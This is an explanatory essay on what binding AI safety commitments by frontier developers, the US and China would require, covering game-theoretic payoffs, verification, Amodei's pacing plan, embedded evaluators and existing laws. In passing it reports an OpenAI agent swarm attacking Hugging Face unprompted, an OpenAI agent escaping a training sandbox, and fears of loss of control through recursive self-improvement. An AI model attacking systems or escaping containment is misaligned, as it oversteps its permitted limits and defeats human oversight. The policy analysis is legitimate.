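# What it would take for AI companies, the United States and China to make binding AI safety commitments

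## What counts as a binding commitment, and why no one wants to slow down alone

A binding commitment on AI safety is an obligation under law, contract or treaty that limits how a company or state develops advanced AI, with consequences for breaking it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The dangers these limits address include people losing control of AI systems, AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, named all of these when he called on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

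Many proposals for limiting those dangers rest on the claim that binding commitments need both company buy-in and political will in the United States and China. Company buy-in means that the leading developers are willing to accept limits, help design them and bear the burdens they impose. Political will means that a government's leaders are ready to commit money, use their influence and make concessions to reach an agreement and enforce it. Technical work on AI treaties often assumes that political will exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, defines it as "committed support from key decision-makers" and assumes a substantial amount of it.

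The parties are a few frontier developers and the two governments with authority over them. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division are the main ones in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among those in China. Newcomers find it hard to join them because frontier training takes so much compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure compute in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). In the United States, the president negotiates with foreign states, Congress writes the statutes, and the Senate must consent to treaties. In China, the Communist Party leadership makes the decisions, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties.

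### Three readings of "need"

The claim can mean that each condition is necessary, which a single counterexample would disprove. If a legislature imposed limits over the whole industry's objections, company buy-in would not be necessary, at least for those limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that cooperation with China may also be unnecessary if strong export controls on chips and very strong security around trained models preserve the American lead. Whether China is needed also depends on the commitment. The United States could require American developers to admit outside inspectors without China's consent, but a cap on how fast the most capable models improve would be harder to defend without China, because a rival not bound by the cap would gain ground for as long as it lasted.

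Limits probably won't follow just because the companies and both governments want them. They could all sincerely prefer a slowdown and still fail to get one, because no one can tell whether the others are keeping to it.

The remaining reading is that one condition must come first. In the first step of Amodei's plan, frontier developers give embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors, lasting and employee-like access to their work. Next, companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and on pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Then democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order. His main reason for urgency is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.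 In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to who is proposing the plan. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

Someone can accept one of these readings without accepting the others. For example, they may think both conditions are necessary, doubt that they are sufficient, and have no view on which should come first.

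### From pledge to treaty

"Commitment" covers instruments of very different strength. Pledges, policies, contracts and statutes bind companies, while understandings, executive agreements and treaties bind governments.

| Form | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | No one as such; staff, customers and the press can make a breach embarrassing | The company stops keeping it |
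| Published company policy | The company's own managers and board | The company issues a new version |
| Contract | The other party, in court or arbitration | The term runs out, the parties agree to end it, or one side breaches and pays |
| Domestic law | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | The legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Political understanding between states | No court; the other government can only react | Either government drops it |
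| Executive agreement | The other state, mostly by protest and retaliation | The president withdraws, subject to its exit terms |
| Treaty | The other state, and domestic courts where the treaty or a statute gives them a role | Withdrawal under its terms, which US presidents have carried out alone |

Commitments are listed from weakest to strongest within each group, but the groups themselves are not in order of strength. For example, a domestic statute backed by a regulator constrains a company far more than a political understanding constrains a state.

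Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators is a public pledge. The company has begun to keep it, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but an outsider refused access next year would have no legal claim based on the pledge alone. A safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, is more exact, so outsiders can more easily spot a breach. But the developer can rewrite it. Consumer-protection and securities law may punish a developer that lies about its practices, but one that openly announces a weaker policy will usually escape this liability.

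A contract gives another party the right to sue if a commitment is broken. An evaluator might have a contractual right of access, or a government agency might buy AI services only on condition that the supplier maintains certain safeguards. Contracts between rival developers are complicated by competition law, which restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. This has led to interest in an antitrust waiver, which is a government's assurance that it will not prosecute a specified form of cooperation between competitors.

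Only domestic law can bind a developer that refuses to sign an agreement. Amodei's November essay outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic is taking first steps toward following them voluntarily. Congress can bind a laboratory in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou, because statutes are limited by territory.

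The least binding commitment between states is a political understanding. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such arrangements create no formal legal obligations, so US law does not count them as international agreements, as Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) explains. They can still be very important. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, according to Congressional Research Service (2017) analysts. President Trump left the deal in 2018 without asking Congress.

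Executive agreements and treaties are equally binding on the United States under international law, but under domestic law only a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The president's authority to make an executive agreement can come from a statute, an earlier treaty, or the president's own constitutional powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. Presidents make executive agreements far more often than treaties. The State Department counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements from 1939 to 1989, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*.

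Even a Senate-approved treaty, the most binding form of commitment, is less secure than it looks. President Carter pulled out of the defence treaty with Taiwan in 1978, and when Senator Barry Goldwater objected, the Supreme Court declined to rule, as Ballotpedia's *The Evolution of the Presidency Day 4* recounts. President Trump later left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia. A commitment's exit terms can matter more than whether it is called a treaty. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, but the agreement did not let any party give notice of withdrawal before November 2019, which delayed Trump's exit after he had announced that he intended to leave.

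Treaties bind states, and most do not regulate private firms directly. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, the cap would apply to Anthropic or Alibaba only through each country's domestic law.

### Why neither side slows first

Suppose two rivals, companies or governments, would both prefer a slower race. Each must choose whether to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

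| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A were certain that B would slow, A would still get 2 more by racing, so goodwill from B does not solve the problem.

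One partial remedy is a conditional commitment, a promise, under stated terms, to act only if named others do the same. It protects a side from knowingly slowing alone and ending with 0, but not from a rival who accepts the terms and then races in secret.

Suppose the two sides agree to slow down, and inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a side that races alone. A side that is caught loses *k*. Cheating now yields 5 − *dk* on average and complying yields 3, so cheating leaves a side worse off when *dk* exceeds 2. That requires a penalty above 4 if *d* = 0.5, and above 20 if *d* = 0.1.

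Take *d* = 0.5 and *k* = 6. Cheating on a partner who complies now pays only 2 on average, less than the 3 from complying. But slowing while the other side races still pays 0, against 1 for racing too. Both slowing and both racing are now stable outcomes, in the sense that neither side would want to change course alone. Which of them A should aim for depends on *q*, the chance that A gives to B slowing:

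- slowing pays 3*q* on average
- racing pays 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*

Slowing is better only if 3*q* is greater than 1 + *q*, which means *q* must be above one half. A side that thinks its rival is slightly more likely to cheat than to comply will race, even though the penalty is big enough to deter cheating. In general, the threshold is 1/(*dk* − 1). Doubling the penalty to 12 lowers the threshold to one fifth, but no penalty, however large, brings it to zero.

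Penalties, detection and trust are therefore separate requirements. Even a huge fine or perfect inspection achieves nothing unless breaches are both discovered and penalized. With penalties and detection in place, each side still needs enough confidence in the other to take the first step.

Detection depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A verification system usually combines several checks, and a cheater will look for the weakest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore argues that the overall chance of detection, *d*, is roughly that of the weakest check. If a regime would catch a hidden chip purchase nine times in ten but a secret training run one time in ten, *d* is near 0.1, and the penalty has to be very large to deter cheating.

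Penalties are easier to arrange between companies than between great powers. An American court can fine an American company, but no court can impose *k* on the United States or China without that government's consent. The most likely penalty is therefore that the injured side starts racing again. In the example, this would reduce the cheater's payoff from 5 to 1, so *k* is 4 and detection has to be more likely than not. A model by the economist Li Gan has the same structure with different numbers (Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*). A successful secret advance is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5 and an open race 1.0. Cheating gains 0.7 over mutual restraint if it succeeds, and detection takes away 2.2, so a detection chance of about 32 percent is enough to deter it.

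That requirement is surprisingly modest, but it rests on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, not as estimates. At 32 percent, any secret advance would still have about a two in three chance of succeeding. Those odds may deter a government that judges by average outcomes, but its rival may not feel safe. The countries in Gan's model must also pay for the monitoring themselves, and they refuse the agreement if monitoring costs more than either gains from restraint.

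An agreement can also reduce the temptation to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in ways to enforce rules, argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a party's chance of winning. If an agreement cut the reward for racing alone from 5 to 4, *d* times *k* would need to exceed only 1.

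Trust is the requirement that US-China relations make hardest to meet. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust as an obstacle even to a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, which asks neither country to give up anything in the race. But *q* measures expectation, which can come from sources other than goodwill between governments. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, and that shared warning signs with enforceable brakes could supply that confidence without friendship. The arithmetic partly supports Wagman, since a higher *dk* lowers the confidence each side needs but does not remove the need for it. In Gan's model, too, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even with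 monitoring.

### What the example leaves out

Real races have more than two players. In the war games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), races arose between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. An American developer deciding whether to slow down has to consider competitors both at home and in China, and its government may push it in a different direction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, expect a pause to be rational under a narrower range of conditions when there are more players. They also point out that a state does not have a single set of interests, since a ruling party facing an election may prefer short-term policies that harm the country in the longer term.

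A and B face identical payoffs, but the real players are also unequal. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leader does best to pause, because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower sees a chance to overtake and races. In Gan's results, an agreement is harder to enforce when the two sides are closer to equal. In his main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused, because it relies heavily on ideas that spread from the leader and has less compute of its own. With as much compute as the leader, that follower needs only 4.4 months, which leaves less time to respond to cheating and requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it.

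Disagreement about the danger of AI matters most, because the payoffs from racing depend on that danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build AI that can substitute for human thought in most economic and military tasks. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. When *c* is greater, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both accelerate. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the threshold is *c* = 2.

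How much danger it takes to make a mutual halt stable is a matter of judgement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI is enough if that would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good. If it would be only as bad as winning is good, the chance must reach 50 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma label and calls the race a "trust dilemma". In all of these models, the danger can deter each side from racing, as a penalty would, but it does not assure either side that the other will hold back.

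It also doesn't help much if only one side sees the risk. With the original numbers and no inspectors or fines, suppose the risk leads A to value racing alone at only 2, while B still values it at 5. A would now slow down if it expected B to do the same. But A knows that B will race regardless, so A does better to race too and get 1 instead of 0. Abraham and colleagues therefore make cooperation depend on a shared assessment of the risk and on each country being able to verify what the other is doing.

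## The case for companies acting first

The main argument for starting with the companies is that a developer can limit itself without anyone's consent. It can admit inspectors, delay a training run or publish a risk assessment before Congress passes a law or the United States and China reach an agreement. Supporters need only believe that such steps reduce some risk now and make later agreements easier to reach, not that they are enough.

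### What developers can do before governments

AI developers keep most details of their training methods and compute confidential, so a legislature that wants to limit dangerous training has little information for deciding what to measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of capability in November 2026 and published the company's own scores on it. The measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A regulator would have needed the company's data to make the same proposal.

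Companies can also move faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the pace of AI progress. Models that could hardly program four years earlier, he writes, now do most of the programming at the leading developers. On 12 September, Amodei promised that his own company, Anthropic, would admit embedded evaluators. Less than five weeks later, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the first team had begun to get access.

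The most ambitious part of the case is that companies can compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". His November essay describes several ways this could work. Other developers can adopt safety techniques once a company publishes them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented staff, so rivals copy the practices to keep up. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over, and that those companies then almost always become much more interested in it.

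This changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In the original version, each company gets 3 if both slow and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If staff and customers prefer the more careful company, and this moves an amount *s* from the lone racer to the rival that slowed, the racer gets 5 − *s* and the rival gets *s*.

- If *s* is below 1, both still race.
- If *s* is between 1 and 2, one company slows and the other races.
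- If *s* is above 2, each does better by slowing, whatever the other does.

How strong the preference must be depends on how much a company has to sacrifice to adopt the practice. Admitting evaluators is a fairly small burden, so a modest preference among recruits might be enough to spread it. Giving up months of progress is a much larger sacrifice, and recruits and customers would have to care a great deal. Amodei's recruiting story shows that rivals took an interest in a practice, but not that they would give up a lead.

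Voluntary practice can also make later laws easier to pass. Companies that already do something cannot easily tell a legislature that it is impossible, and the legislature has a working model to copy. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, asked for something similar when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. He wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate "even before the USG gets involved". But *Pacing the Frontier* also asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

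### Amodei's September plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, which had made AI advance much faster since about the summer. He feared it could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

Amodei's other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The economic damage was minimal, but he argues that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he wants every frontier developer to act as if the July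 attack had been by its own agents.

Pacing would mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them, whereas they can learn a lot from today's models. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

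Anthropic committed unilaterally to only one of the plan's three steps, admitting embedded evaluators, and it called on governments to make its rivals do the same. Another step, coordination among companies in democracies, depends on the other companies and on government support, which is needed partly because of antitrust law. The remaining step, global coordination, is a job for governments, and Amodei asks them only to attempt it "to the extent this is possible".

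Anthropic did not promise in September to slow down on its own. Evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, but their presence does not slow it down. When Amodei said that developers could gain time without losing commercial advantage or the American lead, he was describing a coordinated strategy.

Anthropic had already explained why it would not go further alone. Its original safety framework committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that framework, arguing mainly that the level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. A few months later the company said that a pause by one developer would be easier to enact but would mostly let developers that kept going take the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges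 a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

### How embedded evaluators work

In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators check that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models are aligned. They look at the training process as well as the finished model, so they can see problems that a test of the finished model could miss.

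Anthropic's version gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The first team is six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material in private and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess.

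Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is good for access, since bank supervisors also see records that the public never does, but much weaker for authority. A bank cannot send its supervisors away, and their agencies can fine it or order it to stop a practice. Anthropic, by contrast, can revoke any authority METR has over it, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some employees of these companies. Gyges thinks the rules that govern accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from an audit of Anthropic.

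METR's main power is to publish. Bank supervisors generally keep their findings about a particular bank confidential, but they can act on them, whereas METR has to rely on public reaction. Anthropic's right to redact is therefore important. In November METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim for anyone who wants a slower race, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might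 have read it differently.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers could not have known how much was missing. Embedded evaluators therefore raise the chance that someone will detect a broken promise, but they add no penalty beyond bad publicity and its consequences.

### Endorsements, promises and actions

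On the day the essay appeared, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But their leaders committed to different things.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He also called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that "we will do the same". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right", as Constantin reports, but made no promise. Stephanie Chan, who signed the employees' statement, named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the leaders who had publicly backed "the ability to slow down". This is weaker than backing a slowdown, because a company can want that ability without agreeing to use it.

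Altman went further over the following days. He backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. At the end of the month, six companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House, pledging internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

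On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a new statement on pacing. The table sorts the companies' main measures by how far each measure had progressed. The details of Anthropic's delay and waiting period come from *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and the details of OpenAI's pause and proposal come from Constantin.

| Company | Measure | Status |
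|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Begun in October |
| Anthropic | Delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of its next model | Carried out; the company may extend it |
| Anthropic | 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later models' capabilities | Promised, as an experiment |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators | Promised in September |
| OpenAI | Pause in training and testing its most capable models | Carried out in September, by the company's account |
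| OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people | Proposed to all developers |

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a developer will accept a real disadvantage without waiting for its rivals. The company put off pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei also says that Anthropic has paused model launches.

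The 14-day wait is much more modest. It addresses recursive self-improvement by briefly keeping each new frontier model out of the research that would make its successors more capable. In the same essay, Amodei suggests that the law should require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so his company's voluntary wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He points out that if Anthropic were to lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models, six waits would delay that point by only 84 days, even assuming no progress during the waits. He also objects that Amodei will adopt the longer period only if competitors do the same. He thinks someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally.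 This argument is persuasive only if Anthropic's plan is likely to end in catastrophe, as Häggström believes. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and he presents the 14 days as a first small step.

OpenAI's September pause came after one of its agents escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argues that cautious developers need shared rules to avoid being left behind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold would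 depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

As Constantin notes, the proposal does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Rivals could not tell what they would be accepting, so the proposal is not yet even a conditional commitment. Altman had already gone over three pacing proposals that the industry was discussing with OpenAI's staff. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace the technology at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

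### Does a careful leader slow the race or feed it?

Amodei admits to a tension in his strategy, since a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces its rivals to run both races. Whether that is a good trade depends on how safe the "top" is, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's version woefully inadequate.

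He also draws on Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its good influence. The case for staying in front then depends on how much influence it would lose, which Amodei doesn't estimate when he makes the concession. Mowshowitz also has a smaller worry about the recruiting argument. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

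Amodei answers by citing Anthropic's record, saying the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing even when it has to give something up, and sometimes doesn't. The record can't settle whether AI is less dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic, as Amodei claims, because no one can observe what would have happened without the company. But we can observe which practices rivals copy. Altman matched the promise on evaluators within a day, but that promise required little sacrifice. OpenAI's pause required more, but it followed OpenAI's own accident, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. For now, the race to the top has more support as an account of how safeguards that require little sacrifice spread than as a way to slow anyone down.

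Some critics want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop without waiting for anyone else, a proposal they call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström supports it, as do Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, who both wrote replies to an essay against it. The disagreement is largely about how others would respond to a sudden stop. If it alarmed governments enough to make them act, that might matter far more than the direct delay. If it didn't, the remaining developers would take the lead, as Anthropic predicts. Amodei also argues that stopping would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that no one could build AI safely.

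### Money and motives

One suspicion is that the promises are marketing. Anthropic filed a draft for a share offering in early June, about three months before Amodei called for a slowdown, according to The Decoder. Lotz notes that the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks when Amodei published his November essay. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that it was "a genuine call to slow down" and said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

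The timing does not prove much. A reputation for safety may reassure investors, but a chief executive who wants slower progress may also worry them. What a company gives up is a better test of sincerity, so the six-week delay is stronger evidence than either essay. Amodei replies that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", and that it has argued for regulation even when this led critics to accuse it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have a cost but said it was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. That reason is partly commercial, which makes the promise more believable as long as customers and voters are watching.

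A more serious worry is that a sincere promise becomes harder to keep. Public shareholders expect growth, and they will notice what each delay costs. Anthropic has some protection because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. But this mostly allows the directors to choose caution. It doesn't require them to keep any particular safeguard, and they could end the 14-day wait without breaking a contract or a law.

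## The case for binding companies by law, with or without their consent

A law would take that choice away from the directors. Governments regulate aircraft, cars and drugs without waiting for the manufacturers to agree. If the same holds for AI, the companies' agreement may help but isn't necessary. Amodei accepts much of this argument. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defector would be enough to put the public at risk.

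### Karpf's objection to self-regulation

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, thinks Amodei means what he writes. But he expects commercial ambition to override caution whenever the two conflict, leading Anthropic to revise any promise that gets in its way. He also observes that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing practices that Anthropic has already adopted. Such rules would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

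Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. He expects money to undermine their independence if they lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have. In his view, an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the person at the next desk earns will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, while one who earns as much will depend on the industry's own funders. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

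The Enron comparison supports a slightly different conclusion from Karpf's, that a legal mandate isn't enough if the company controls who inspects it. American securities law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose and paid Andersen, which also sold it consulting services. The aftermath supports Karpf's argument better. The big accounting firms had fought off much of a weaker reform in 2000, but after Enron and other scandals Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, by 99 votes to none in the Senate. The Act created a public board to inspect auditors and stopped them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

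### Laws that already bind developers

Four sets of rules already apply to frontier developers whether or not they agree to them. The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they trained it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the largest developers. China's Interim Measures for generative AI cover services that companies offer to the Chinese public.

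| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ FLOP | Document the model; above the threshold, also evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
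| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; the safety-framework duty and the fines apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds similar to California's | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
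| China's Interim Measures | Public services able to influence opinion or mobilize people, with no compute threshold | Pass a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |

The EU combines compulsion with consent by pairing the Act with a voluntary code of practice. Signing the code gives a developer a recognized way to show that it is complying with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to prove its compliance in some other way.

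SB 53 makes safety frameworks more binding. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can now be fined. It may still weaken the framework, but must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

China has the strictest pre-release requirements. In practice, a provider cannot launch a chatbot to the public until the Cyberspace Administration has accepted its filing, which includes the results of the provider's own tests. The official testing standard concentrates on what the model will say, starting with politically forbidden content. The Measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could build and use a dangerous system in-house without being subject to them. China has shown that a state can make every developer get permission before a public launch, although it has mostly used this power to control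 content.

Most of the fines are too small to change a company's decision about whether to race. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $300 million, or about 11 days of revenue. The fine for one violation in California would be less than an hour of revenue. None of these laws caps how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may improve it. The EU law comes closest, since it lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market.

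### How Washington took two models offline

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme centred on cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or pre-approval for new models.

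Even this was contentious. Trump rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR describes the final order as scaled back, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical, so it is unclear how much the objection achieved beyond delay.

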